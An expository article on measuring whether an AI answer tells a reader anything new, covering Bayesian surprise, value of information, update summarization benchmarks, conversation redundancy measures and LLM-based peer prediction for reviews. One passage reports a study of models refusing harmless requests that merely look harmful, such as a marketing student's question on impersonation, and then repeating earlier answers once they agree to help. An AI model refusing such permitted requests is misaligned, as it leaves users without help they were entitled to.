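# Measuring whether an AI answer tells the user anything they did not already know

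## What it means for an answer to be new to its reader

An AI assistant's answer is informative to a particular person when reading it changes what that person knows or believes about the question. Developers routinely measure whether answers are correct, stay on topic and please people. Measuring whether an answer tells its reader anything new is harder, because that depends on the reader as well as the text. Linguists, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have each worked out part of the problem, mostly for purposes other than grading chatbots.

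Suppose someone who has slept badly for a year asks an assistant how to fall asleep faster. The assistant replies that a regular bedtime and a dark, cool bedroom help, that coffee in the evening can keep people awake, and that it is better to put the phone away well before bed. All of this is true, but the person has already heard it from a doctor and a sister, believes it, and has acted on it for months.

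A reviewer checking the answer against medical guidance would find no error, and one checking it for relevance would find that every sentence bears on falling asleep. Both would give the same marks if the asker were a teenager who had never thought about sleep and for whom half of the answer was new, because neither check considers what the asker already knows. The bad sleeper and the teenager differ in their prior knowledge, which is what a person knows or believes about a question before reading the answer. For the bad sleeper, the whole answer is restatement, meaning content the reader already knew and believed. Belief matters because someone who has heard the warning about coffee but doubts it can still learn something from a good reason to accept it.

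Developers also judge answers by preference, asking raters to score answers or pick the better of two. They then fit a preference model to many such choices and train the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A preference model can also replace the human rater as an automated judge. Developers and users can compare finished assistants by preference too. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) describes the public leaderboard LMArena, where users talk to two randomly chosen models and say which they prefer. A lead of 100 rating points means that users prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. These votes don't record what the voter knew beforehand, so separate evidence is needed to tell whether raters reward answers that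 repeat what they already know.

### Four senses of "new"

Researchers who score the novelty of a text may mean that it is new to its reader, to most people, to the conversation so far, or to the model's training data. Only novelty to the reader determines whether the reader learned anything. It is also the hardest kind to observe, and studies often measure novelty to most people or to the conversation instead.

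Scoring an answer against what most people know avoids having to ask each reader what they know. In *CollabSciReM*, Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026) trained models to hold research conversations. Part of the reward was for novelty, which an AI judge assessed by looking for insights that are not commonly known. Domain experts who did not know which model they were reading rated the resulting output significantly more novel than that of a variant trained on a general-purpose reward. Scoring against common knowledge therefore gave some indication of what is new even to people who know a field well. But an expert and a beginner can still disagree completely about whether the same reply is new, and a single novelty score cannot reflect that difference.

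People also disagree about what is commonly known. Nguyen and colleagues used ratings of 4,407 everyday statements by 2,046 people, each of whom read 50 and marked whether they agreed and whether they thought most others would. For the claim that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, 89% agreed and every rater expected most people to agree. For the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up", only 12 of 21 raters expected most people to agree. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, a summary from a computational social science group at the University of Pennsylvania, reports an earlier analysis of the same ratings, which looked for groups of people who all agreed on the same set of claims. Most such groups contained few people or few claims. That finding relies on a model that filled in the ratings people had not given, and agreeing with a statement differs from having already known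 it. Even with these limits, the results suggest that one rater's idea of what is obvious is a poor guide to another's.

It is easier to check whether information is new to the conversation, because the transcript is available. Birner's *Discourse Functions at the Periphery* describes a distinction that the linguist Ellen Prince drew in 1992 between what is new to a discourse and what is new to the hearer. A *Chicago Tribune* story that opens with the name of the governor of Illinois introduces someone new to the article whom its readers already know. The $3.6 billion construction budget in the same sentence is new to both the article and its readers. Prince called material that the hearer knows but nobody has yet mentioned "unused". The advice to the bad sleeper is all of this kind, so it would pass a check for repetition within the chat. Prince also preferred the term "assumed familiarity",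 because only an omniscient observer could know what two people actually share. Speakers have to guess what their hearer knows, and an assistant must do the same, often from one typed line.

In *CIG*, Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026) had people rate how new each contribution was to a conversation, on a scale from 1 to 4. The conversations were 80 segments from television debates and community meetings, and raters saw the topic, a summary of earlier claims and the three preceding utterances. Repetition, paraphrase and common sense all get the lowest score, and a new framework or line of reasoning gets the highest. Because common sense counts as old, the scale mixes novelty to the conversation with novelty to most people. Raters agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) of 0.51 for the debates and 0.58 for the meetings. Chen and colleagues also collected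 ratings of how far each contribution advanced the group's understanding. They found that a contribution's weakest aspect effectively capped this overall score, so being on topic did not make up for a lack of novelty. In this design, the group's prior knowledge is what its members have said aloud, so a contribution can score well even if someone in the room already knew it.

Novelty to the training data answers a different question, namely whether a model composes or copies. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and define the novelty of an output *y* as its distance from the nearest training document *d*:

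novelty(*y*) = min over all *d* of [ 1 − cos( φ(*y*), φ(*d*) ) ]

Here φ is the embedding and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way. A close paraphrase of a training document therefore scores near zero. Davydov and colleagues point out that nonsense scores high because nothing in the training data resembles it, so in their tests on particular tasks they kept only outputs that passed a correctness check.

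In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep nonsense from scoring well by taking the harmonic mean of two numbers between 0 and 1: the share of short word sequences that never occur in the training data, and a score for quality. The harmonic mean is high only when both numbers are, so 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. They also warn that a novice judge might give top marks to a text without realising that the model had copied it word for word. The novice would have misjudged the text's originality but may well have read something new, since a training corpus holds far more than any person has read. A model can also put the advice about coffee into a sentence that nobody has written before without telling the bad sleeper anything new.

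### From prior knowledge to a number

Measuring novelty to a reader requires elicitation, which is any procedure for finding out what a person knows or believes, such as a quiz, a forecast or a rating. The formulas below assume that elicitation yields probabilities. In them, *q*(*h*) is the probability that a reader gives to a possible answer *h* before reading, and *p*(*h*) is the probability afterwards. The change from *q* to *p* is the belief update.

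Its size needs a definition. According to Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, only data that substantially change an observer's beliefs are surprising, however rare the data may be. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

Bayesian surprise = Σ *p*(*h*) × log₂ [ *p*(*h*) / *q*(*h*) ]

The sum is over all possible answers, and the result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. If *p* equals *q*, every logarithm is zero, so the surprise is zero. The same text can surprise one reader but not another, or the same reader on one day but not the next.

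Itti and Baldi distinguish surprise from improbability. An observation that is very improbable under two rival hypotheses alike favours neither, so it carries little surprise. The same is true of an answer full of obscure statistics that do not bear on the question. To test their measure of surprise, they had eight people watch 50 video clips and found that 72% of gaze shifts went to places on the screen that the measure rated as more surprising than average. They calculated surprise from simple models of image patches and left out whatever the viewers believed about the scenes, so the experiment supports a link between surprise and attention but does not show how well the measure describes readers.

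Later work uses a language model as the observer. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that looks for surprising scientific hypotheses in data. It asks a model many times whether a hypothesis is true and counts the yes answers, then asks again with the test results included and computes Bayesian surprise from the two sets of replies. Because the prior is the model's, a result that counts as surprising may already be known to a specialist. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that if the prior never changes, a finding still registers as surprising even when earlier findings imply it, and proposes updating the prior after each discovery. The same applies to conversation. When an assistant's second reply spells out what its first reply implied, it should be compared with the reader's beliefs after the first reply, because comparing it with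 beliefs recorded before the chat would overstate how much it added.

Bayesian surprise is indifferent to truth. Accuracy gain is not: it measures how much closer to the truth a person's beliefs are after the answer than before. One way to compute it is the logarithmic score, usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, which is the logarithm of the probability that a person gave to what turned out to be right. With *h*\* for the right answer,

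accuracy gain = log₂ *p*(*h*\*) − log₂ *q*(*h*\*)

The score is strictly proper, meaning that people get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they actually hold. The forecasting site Metaculus grades predictions with this score, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), while Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

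Averaging the accuracy gain over the possible answers, weighted by the reader's new probabilities, gives the formula for Bayesian surprise. Surprise is therefore the accuracy gain that readers would expect if they trusted their new beliefs, and that expectation is wrong when an answer has misled them.

Then there is the use a person makes of the answer. Ronald Howard argued in 1966 that probabilities alone, without the consequences that hang on them, cannot show how much uncertainty matters to someone who has to decide. The value of information is how much better a person's decisions can be expected to turn out with the information than without it, so advice is worth only what it adds to what the person already knows. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give the formula for a single piece of news that has already arrived:

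value = E*ₚ*[ *u*(best action under *p*) ] − E*ₚ*[ *u*(best action under *q*) ]

Here *u* is the payoff and E*ₚ* is the average under the new beliefs. The formula uses the new beliefs to compare what the person would do now with what they would have done before. Howard's value, which a person can work out before seeing the news, is the average of this quantity over everything the news might be.

Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem, and they prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions. News never carries a negative amount of information, news that doesn't change beliefs carries none, and the order in which someone reads two pieces of news doesn't change the total on average. Bayesian surprise is a valid measure, but the number of percentage points by which a belief moved is not, though it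 is probably the most natural way to report a belief update.

If we measure how much a reader learns by adding up the changes in their probability for a claim, the total can depend on the order in which they learn things, even though they end up knowing the same thing. A reader who starts at 50% and learns the truth moves 50 points, and a hint that arrives afterwards adds nothing. If the hint comes first and moves the reader 25 points, to either 75% or 25%, learning the truth then adds 37.5 points on average, for a total of 62.5. Squaring each change before adding gives an average total of 0.25 in either order, with probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

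### Three answers to an A-or-B question

A user must pick option A or B and earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. The best policy is to pick whichever option seems more likely to be right. The table shows three users, each of whom reads a different answer.

| Case | Belief in A | Bayesian surprise | Accuracy gain if A is right | Choice | Value by the user's new beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
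| (a) | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.29 bits | +0.44 bits | A, still A | 0 |
| (b) | 0.55 to 0.45 | 0.03 bits | −0.29 bits | A, then B | 0.10 |
| (c) | 0.70 to 0.20 | 0.77 bits | −1.81 bits | A, then B | 0.60 |

In case (a) the surprise is 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.70) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.30), or 0.42 − 0.13 = 0.29 bits. The user is much more confident and, if A is right, more accurate. But the user would have picked A anyway, so the answer has no value for this decision.

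The answer in case (b) moves the user's belief by ten points and produces a tenth of the surprise, but it also moves that belief across the 50% line. Under the new beliefs, the expected payoff is 0.55 for B and 0.45 for A, so the switch is worth 0.10. Frankel and Kamenica give a sharper example of the same point. A move from 0.49 to 0.9 changes the choice, while a move of almost the same size, from 0.51 to 0.9, does not. In the A-or-B game, the first move is worth 0.80 and the second is worth nothing.

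Before reading the answer, the user in case (b) could not know whether it would raise or lower the belief. Suppose it was equally likely to lower the belief to 0.45 or raise it to 0.65. The gain would be 0.10 if the belief fell and zero if it rose, so the expected gain before reading was 0.05.

In case (c), A is right and the answer is false. This answer is by far the most surprising of the three, at 0.77 bits. The user now trusts the wrong option and would value the answer at 0.60, because B appears to have an expected payoff of 0.80, against 0.20 for A. The actual payoff drops from 1 to 0, and the logarithmic score falls by 1.81 bits. The formula for value cannot show this loss, because it evaluates both options using the user's new beliefs and never gives a negative result. A study that records only how far people's beliefs moved would rank the false answer first. To detect the harm, researchers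 need a question whose right answer they know or a decision whose outcome they can observe.

### When restatement is useful

Restatement can still be useful. Chen and colleagues note that reiterations usually score low on their scale but may support a discussion indirectly. Birner's account of English word order shows one way they can do this. Familiar material tends to come early in a sentence and new material late, because the familiar part links the sentence to what the hearer already has in mind. An answer that left out everything its reader knew could be hard to follow, so some restatement is needed to get the new part across.

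A reminder can help even though it tells people something they already know. A traveller may know that their passport expires in March but not think of it while booking a flight for April. A quiz beforehand would have shown that the traveller knew the date, so the formulas would put both the surprise and the value of the reminder at zero, even though it saves the trip. The formulas wrongly assume that people use everything they know when they make a decision.

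Confirmation is close to restatement. The user in case (a) already leaned towards A, and the answer agreed. If the only options are A and B, the extra confidence has no value because the user chooses A either way. Suppose the user can also pay 0.10 to find out for certain before choosing. At a belief of 0.70, checking is worthwhile because a sure win minus the fee leaves 0.90. At 0.95, the user does better by choosing A without checking. The confirming answer now spares the user an unnecessary check and is worth 0.05, even though the text and the change of belief are the same. Someone who was already certain would get no such benefit.

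An answer may reassure someone without changing what they believe. A parent may already know that their child's mild fever will almost certainly pass, and still feel calmer after reading it again. If worry had raised the parent's estimate of the danger and the answer corrected it, carefully asking the parent to estimate the danger before and after reading would detect the change. Otherwise, the parent benefits only by feeling better, and a measure of knowledge will miss that.

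## Summaries for readers who have seen the earlier documents

Surprise, accuracy gain and value all depend on what a reader believed beforehand, which no text records. In the 2000s, researchers in automatic summarization avoided this problem by specifying which documents the reader had already read and treating those as the reader's prior knowledge. Anyone with the same documents can then check whether a summary repeats them.

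The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a shared test of this kind at its Text Analysis Conferences in 2008 and 2009. NIST's *TAC 2008 Update Summary Task* (2008) contains the instructions for the people who wrote the model summaries. It describes their imagined reader as an educated American adult who follows a news story, falls behind, and dislikes how often the articles repeat each other. Each topic had 20 articles in date order. The writers summarized the ten earliest, called Set A, in up to 100 words. They then summarized the ten later ones, Set B, at the same length for someone who had already read the Set A articles in full. This update summary was meant to highlight new information, including corrections to earlier reports.

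*Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak, 2008) describes how NIST scored the systems of 33 teams on 48 topics. Four people wrote model summaries for each topic, and assessors compared the small pieces of content in them. Each piece is worth one point for every model summary that contains it. In a story about a Russian mini-submarine, all four writers mentioned that it was trapped underwater, so that fact was worth 4 points. Only one mentioned the crew's medical examination, so that was worth 1. A system's Pyramid score is the total points for the pieces in its summary, divided by the most that a summary with an average number of pieces could earn. A summary with 6 points out of a possible 18 scores 0.33.

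A summary gets no credit for repeating Set A unless the model summaries repeat it too, and the repetition uses up part of its 100 words. The Pyramid score therefore measures novelty only indirectly. It depends on what the model writers thought a reader of Set A would still want to know, and nobody tested what such a reader remembered.

The automatic systems averaged 0.260 on the summaries of Set A and 0.204 on the updates, a significant drop. The human writers' scores fell only slightly, from 0.663 to 0.630. Because the systems' readability also stayed the same, their difficulty seems to have been choosing content. NIST's baseline, which copied the opening of the latest article, was the most readable automatic entry but scored only 0.163 for content, so being recent was not enough.

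NIST had already tried to judge novelty sentence by sentence, in the Novelty track of its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) from 2002 to 2004. *Novelty Detection* (Soboroff and Harman, 2005) explains that systems had to pick out sentences that were relevant to a topic and contained something that had not appeared earlier in the same set of documents. NIST deliberately left out anything else the user might know, on the assumption that the user would tolerate reading it again.

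In 2004 the assessors marked 8.4% of sentences as both relevant and new, while the systems marked 41%. Even when NIST told the systems which sentences were relevant, most did only slightly better than if they had called all of those sentences new. People found the task hard too. A second assessor typically agreed with 60% of the first assessor's choices of relevant sentences but only 35% of the choices of new ones, partly because there were fewer new sentences to agree on. The trial run in 2002 had a different problem. Assessors accepted so few sentences as relevant, typically 2%, that later sentences had little to repeat, and they called 93% of the relevant ones new.

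### A formula for what a summary adds

*A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* (Peyrard, 2019) gives a general formula for summarizing documents for a reader with some background knowledge. The model represents a text as a probability distribution over semantic units, which are atomic pieces of information. P*ₛ*(ω) is the share of the summary *S* given to the unit ω. The source documents *D* also have a distribution, P*ᴅ*, as does the reader's background knowledge *K*. A high probability in *K* means the reader knows that unit well. In the update task, *D* is Set B and *K* is Set A.

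These probabilities differ from the ones in the formula for Bayesian surprise, where *q*(*h*) was how likely the reader thought an answer was to be right. Here P*ᴋ*(ω) is the unit's share of the reader's background, *K*, so a reader can be certain of a fact even if its share is small.

Peyrard defines three quantities. Redundancy depends on the entropy of the summary, which is highest when the summary gives equal space to every unit:

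H(*S*) = −Σ P*ₛ*(ω) × log₂ P*ₛ*(ω)

Redundancy is the highest possible entropy minus H(*S*), so a summary that keeps returning to one unit is very redundant. Relevance is high when the summary concentrates on what is common in the sources:

Relevance = Σ P*ₛ*(ω) × log₂ P*ᴅ*(ω)

Informativeness has the same form, with *K* in place of *D* and the sign reversed, so that it is high when the summary concentrates on what is rare in the reader's background:

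Informativeness = −Σ P*ₛ*(ω) × log₂ P*ᴋ*(ω)

This quantity is the cross-entropy of the summary with *K*. It is the average surprise of meeting the summary's units while expecting the background's.

Suppose Set A was mostly about the trapped submarine and briefly mentioned a British rescue robot, so that *K* = (0.8, 0.2). A summary that covers only the submarine scores −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits, and one that covers only the robot scores −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits. A summary that splits its space equally between the two scores 1.32 bits.

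The familiar summary scores more than zero even though the reader knows all of it, because the probabilities in *K* must add up to 1. The more units a reader knows, the smaller the share each one can have. A summary made up entirely of known units scores 10 bits for a reader who knows 1,024 units equally well, but only 1 bit for a reader who knows two equally well. The formula can therefore rank summaries for one reader, but it can't show that an expert learned more from a text than a beginner did.

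The problem is worse if Set A never mentioned the robot. Then *K* = (1, 0), and because −log₂ 0 is infinite, any summary that mentions the robot has infinite informativeness, whether it contains one new word or thirty. Peyrard suggests a simple version of *K* that gives equal probability to everything the user knows and zero to everything else. Taken literally, that version fails whenever a summary contains something the user does not know, which is the case the formula is meant to handle.

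The usual remedy is to pretend that every word has occurred at least once. *A Bayesian Method to Incorporate Background Knowledge during Automatic Text Summarization* (Louis, 2014) adds one to the count of every word, including words missing from the background. If Set A mentioned the submarine eight times, the robot twice and an inquiry never, the adjusted counts are 9, 3 and 1. The inquiry then has a probability of 1/13 and scores 3.70 bits. Adding 0.1 instead of 1 would give it 6.69 bits. The score of a completely new item thus depends heavily on a number the researcher picks, which has nothing to do with the reader.

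To combine the three quantities, Peyrard looks for a weight *f* that says how much each unit deserves to be in the summary, given its probability *d* in the sources and *k* in the background. If two units are equally common in the sources, the less familiar one should weigh more. If they are equally familiar, the one that is more common in the sources should. Peyrard also requires the logarithm of *f* to be a weighted sum of the logarithms of *d* and *k*, plus a constant, and all the weights to add up to 1. Only one form meets these conditions:

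*f* = *d*^α / (*C* × *k*^β)

Here α and β are positive numbers that set the importance of relevance and informativeness, and *C* makes the weights add up to 1. The best summary is the one whose distribution is closest to these weights, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Writing out that divergence and dropping the constant gives the combined score:

Score = −redundancy + α × relevance + β × informativeness

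Let α and β both equal 1, and suppose Set B gives the submarine and the robot equal space. Dividing 0.5 by 0.8 for the submarine and by 0.2 for the robot gives 0.625 and 2.5, which normalize to weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The ideal summary therefore spends a fifth of its space on the familiar submarine. A summary about only the robot is more informative, at 2.32 bits against 1.92, but its combined score is 0.32 bits lower because it has no variety.

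### Agreement with human scores

Peyrard tested the formula on the systems' summaries from both conferences, using single words as the units and setting α and β to 1. For the update summaries, *K* was the word frequencies of Set A. For the summaries of Set A, which Peyrard calls generic, *K* was a uniform distribution over the words in the source documents.

The table shows how well each score agreed with the Pyramid scores, measured by Kendall's tau. Tau compares how two scores order each pair of summaries, and it runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Without ties, a tau of .211 means the two scores order about 61 pairs in 100 the same way, and a tau of .086 means they do so for about 54.

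| Score | Generic | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | .091 | .086 |
| Relevance | .212 | .192 |
| Closeness to the sources (Kullback–Leibler) | .204 | .176 |
| Combined score | .294 | .211 |

Informativeness correlated positively with the assessors' scores, but much more weakly than relevance did. The assessors were checking how much of the model summaries' content each system had included, not rating novelty, so the weaker correlation doesn't show that people dislike novelty or don't care about it.

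Informativeness on its own also doesn't measure whether a summary stays on topic. A summary of the submarine story that switched to tennis would score very well because tennis is rare in Set A, but its Pyramid score would rightly be low. Comparing single words adds to the problem. "Rescued" and "not rescued" share a word but report opposite outcomes, while "sub" and "submarine" count as different information. A system can therefore raise its informativeness score by using unusual words for familiar facts.

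In the generic task, the uniform *K* contains almost no information about prior knowledge. If the sources contain *n* different words, each has a probability of 1/*n*, so every summary that uses only those words has an informativeness of exactly log₂ *n*, and the measure can't rank those summaries. The correlation of .091 must come from words outside the sources or from details of the calculation.

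The same algebra gives reason to doubt the .294 figure. Adding a constant to every score does not change the order of the summaries, so with a uniform *K* the combined score should rank them just as closeness to the sources does, and closeness had a correlation of .204. Peyrard and West (2020), in *KLearn*, later tried a uniform *K* on data from the same two conferences and obtained .202. The .294 is therefore poor evidence that accounting for the reader's knowledge helps. The update figure of .211 is a fairer test because its *K* came from documents the reader was assumed to have read. In that test, the combined score was significantly better than the existing methods Peyrard compared it with, but it beat relevance alone by only .019.

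Louis provides better evidence that the background matters, by building a summarizer around Bayesian surprise. The summarizer represents the reader's beliefs as a probability distribution over many possible patterns of word use. In one pattern "Ukraine" might appear with "peaceful", and in another with "riots". The program calculates each word's surprise, which is how much its occurrences in the new articles would shift those beliefs, and picks sentences with surprising words. After choosing a sentence, it sets the surprise of that sentence's words to zero so that the next choice does not repeat them.

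On the 44 update topics of 2009, a program that only matched the word frequencies of the new articles recovered 31.0% of the words in the human summaries. Adding surprise relative to Set A raised this to 33.8%, a significant improvement. Louis also tested ordinary news summaries from 2004, using 5,000 random articles as the background. Adding surprise relative to those articles raised the figure from 30.8% to 32.2%, which was not significant. The topics differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a background helps most when it contains what the reader has read about the story.

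In the study of debates and community meetings described earlier, Chen and colleagues tested which ratings best predicted how far a contribution seemed to advance the group's understanding. Novelty and relevance explained most of the variation, while a rating of how widely the contribution's implications reached added little. However, the raters were judging information gain, and might have answered differently if asked which contribution they liked.

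### The conversation as background knowledge

In a chat with an AI assistant, the earlier messages can serve as Set A. *Quantifying Information Gain and Redundancy in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Gorle, Yadav and Weissman, 2025) proposes two measures based on this idea. Information gain per turn is the amount of new information a reply adds, in bits. The token waste ratio is the fraction of a reply's tokens (the words and word fragments a model produces) that are redundant given the conversation so far. If 150 of a reply's 200 tokens are redundant, the ratio is 0.75.

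The four models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, have since been replaced by newer ones. Information gain fell from turn to turn when nothing new entered the conversation. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words raised the waste ratio. Asking a series of unrelated questions did not reduce the gain compared with asking each one without any history, so a long conversation need not become repetitive. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) also uses information gain to judge whether a conversation is making progress.

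A checklist is a simpler way to avoid counting the same information twice. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, study what happens when a harmless request looks harmful. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, the model refuses, and the user explains that this is for a marketing course. For each of 398 such requests, the researchers listed what a helpful and safe answer would contain, with 18 items on average. A reply's score is the share of the list it covers, and the conversation's score is the share covered by at least one reply, so an item that appears in several replies counts only once.

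Suppose a first reply covers six of 18 items and a second covers the same six plus three more. The replies score 33% and 50%, and the conversation scores 50%. Adding the two replies' scores would have given 83%, because the six repeated items would have counted twice. If the second reply had covered only the original six, it would have scored 33% by itself but added nothing to the conversation's score. Zheng and colleagues use the term "redundant recovery" for this failure, in which the model agrees to help but repeats its earlier answers.

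Across 14 models, the first reply covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the list. By the end of conversations in which the user explained the harmless purpose, coverage had risen to between 37.0% and 75.2%. Repeated items don't count, so the whole increase came from items missing from the first reply. But the researchers built the lists from answers by five AI models and didn't ask any users what they needed to know. An item that every marketing student learned in the first week counts as much as one the student had never heard of.

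Chen and colleagues automated the record of what a discussion has already covered. Their program breaks each contribution into claims and compares each claim with similar ones in its memory. It adds a claim that is new, updates an old one if the new claim contradicts it or makes it more specific, and otherwise leaves the memory unchanged. The number of updates correlated with people's ratings of information gain better than the length of the contribution or the rarity of its words did.

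The program compares a claim only with earlier claims by the same speaker, so that it can preserve disagreements between people. That makes sense in a debate, but in a chat it would inflate a count of what the assistant added. If a user says that rents have risen and the assistant says so too, the program stores the assistant's claim as an addition.

### Having read something and knowing it

A record of what someone has read can overstate what they know, because people skim, forget, and disbelieve some of what they remember. Soboroff and Harman point out that even their assessors had to remember everything they had read on the topic to judge whether a sentence was new. A user who skipped the third paragraph of a long reply may learn something when the next reply repeats it, but the token waste ratio would count the repetition as waste.

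Changes in certainty create a similar problem. Chen and colleagues' program removes the speaker's hedges when it extracts a claim, so "I feel that maybe the transport cost is too high" becomes "The transport cost is too high". If the speaker later becomes certain, the program's memory does not change. A reply that turns a user's suspicion into a well-founded belief could therefore look like repetition.

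For chatbots, the opposite error is probably more serious, because people know a great deal that they never mention in the conversation. The advice to the bad sleeper would count as entirely new, even though people learn about sleep from doctors, relatives and their own experience. Treating earlier texts as all that a reader knows is more reasonable for breaking news, since much of what readers know about this week's events comes from this week's coverage.

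A larger collection of background texts would help only to a limited extent. Peyrard and West note that people often leave common sense unwritten, so how often texts mention something is an unreliable guide to how many people know it. They tried instead to infer *K* from human choices. If a word is prominent in the documents but missing from the human-written summaries, their method treats it as something readers already know. Using this inferred *K* raised the correlation with human scores from .202 to .295. They also inferred a separate *K* for each of 16 annotators and found that averaging several of them predicted the scores better.

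But in a version fitted to human scores, the words that came out as most "known" included "said", "also" and "like", while the "unknown" ones included "nation" and "new". American news readers know all of these words. People leave "said" out of a summary because it carries little content, and we can't tell from omissions alone whether they skipped something because they knew it or because it was dull.

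## Scoring a review by what it adds to common knowledge

Peyrard's *K* has to come from texts or from people's choices, and both leave out much of what everybody knows. A large language model has learned from far more text than any background collection holds, and it can assign a probability to any sentence. Researchers can therefore use its predictions as a stand-in for common knowledge, and count a passage as adding little if the model could have predicted it.

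*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to reward informative reviews of papers and restaurants. One of its examples is a review that says a paper's methods "do not seem very rigorous" but gives no details, so it would fit almost any paper. Reviews are opinions, so an editor who wants to pay more for better ones has no right answer to check them against. The editor could hire people to grade the reviews, but would then need a way to motivate the graders.

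### Paying for a prediction of someone else's report

The method builds on peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005. Two people report on the same item, and each person's payment depends on how well their report predicts the other's.

Suppose Ann and Ben eat at the same restaurant and each reports "good" or "bad". The organiser knows from experience that two diners have the same opinion 80% of the time, whether the meal is good or bad. If Ann reports "good", the organiser predicts an 80% chance that Ben will too, and pays Ann the logarithmic score of that prediction plus a fixed fee. Before the fee, Ann gets log₂ 0.8 = −0.32 if Ben says "good" and log₂ 0.2 = −2.32 if Ben says "bad". If Ann liked the meal and Ben is honest, she earns −0.72 on average by telling the truth and −1.92 by lying.

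Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither diner can gain by being the only one to change. But there are other equilibria. In one, both diners always say "good" without tasting anything, and each scores −0.32 every time, which is better than the honest average. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes it as a general weakness of the 2005 method that uninformative equilibria can score at least as well as truthful ones.

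The organiser also has to know the 80% figure. For ratings, the organiser can calculate it from past data, but nobody can tabulate how often one written review appears alongside another. Lu and colleagues use a language model to estimate that probability.

### Two scores, with and without the abstract

Let *x* be the review to score, *y* another person's review of the same item, and *s* a synopsis that everyone has, such as the paper's abstract. *P* is the model's probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) and the Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism (GSPPM) give *x* these scores:

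GPPM = log *P*(*y* | *x*)

GSPPM = log *P*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

The log probability of a long text is a large negative number that depends heavily on the text's length. Subtracting what the model could predict without *x* gives each score a useful zero:

GPPM gain = log *P*(*y* | *x*) − log *P*(*y*)

GSPPM gain = log *P*(*y* | *x*, *s*) − log *P*(*y* | *s*)

The subtracted term does not involve *x*, so it never changes which of two reviews scores higher against the same peer. The resulting score has the same form as accuracy gain, except that the peer's review replaces the right answer and the model replaces the reader.

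Suppose the peer's review says that the paper proposes a faster way to train image classifiers and that some of its test images also appear in the training data. The abstract states the first point, but only someone who checked the data would find the second. The table shows the probability the model assigns to each point, assuming the points are independent. To keep the example simple, both reviews convey the topic as well as the abstract does, so also showing the model the abstract makes no difference.

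| What the model has read | Topic | Overlap in the data | GPPM gain | GSPPM gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/16 | 1/256 | 0 bits | – |
| The abstract | 1/2 | 1/128 | – | 0 bits |
| A generic review | 1/2 | 1/128 | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| A specific review that mentions the overlap | 1/2 | 1/4 | 9 bits | 5 bits |

Under GPPM, the generic review scores 3 bits for making the topic eight times as likely and 1 bit for making the overlap twice as likely. Under GSPPM it scores zero, because the model could make the same predictions from the abstract. A real generic review would score close to zero rather than exactly zero, because its wording would shift the predictions a little. The specific review keeps the 5 bits that come from the overlap.

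The specific review leads the generic one by 5 bits under both scores. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that if a careless reviewer knows only what the synopsis contains, conditioning on the synopsis doesn't change a careful review's guaranteed lead over a careless one, but reduces its guaranteed lead over an empty one. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, which they call a strong assumption.

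Both scores give credit only for content that helps predict the peer's review. If the specific reviewer had found an error in a proof that the peer overlooked, it would have earned little or no credit, although the paper's authors might have learned more from it than from anything else in the review. Averaging over several peers helps only if at least one of them noticed the error.

### Human reviews against GPT-4's

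Lu and colleagues tested the scores on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2020, when AI-written reviews were rare. They also tested them on 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. A GPT model first rewrote each review in a standard format to remove personal style and superficial content, such as summaries of the paper. Llama 2, an open model, then calculated the probabilities word by word.

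Damaging a review lowered its GPPM score. For the conference reviews, substituting a review of a different paper lowered the score by 20.8 points of log probability on average, and deleting every other sentence lowered it by 5.1. The corresponding drops for Yelp reviews were only 5.0 and 0.5. Lu and colleagues suspect that restaurant reviews are harder to predict from one another because they are shorter and more varied. They did not test GSPPM on Yelp because they had no suitable synopsis of each restaurant.

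For a harder test, they replaced human conference reviews with reviews that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote from the paper. The table gives the human reviews' average lead across 500 comparisons. The two scores have different scales, so the number in parentheses is each lead divided by its standard deviation.

| Score | Lead over GPT-3.5 | Lead over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPPM, rewritten reviews | 10.0 (0.52) | 2.9 (0.14) |
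| GSPPM, rewritten reviews | 9.2 (0.65) | 5.4 (0.36) |
| GPPM, original wording | 8.1 (0.25) | −0.5 (−0.02) |
| GSPPM, original wording | 13.8 (0.58) | 12.9 (0.55) |

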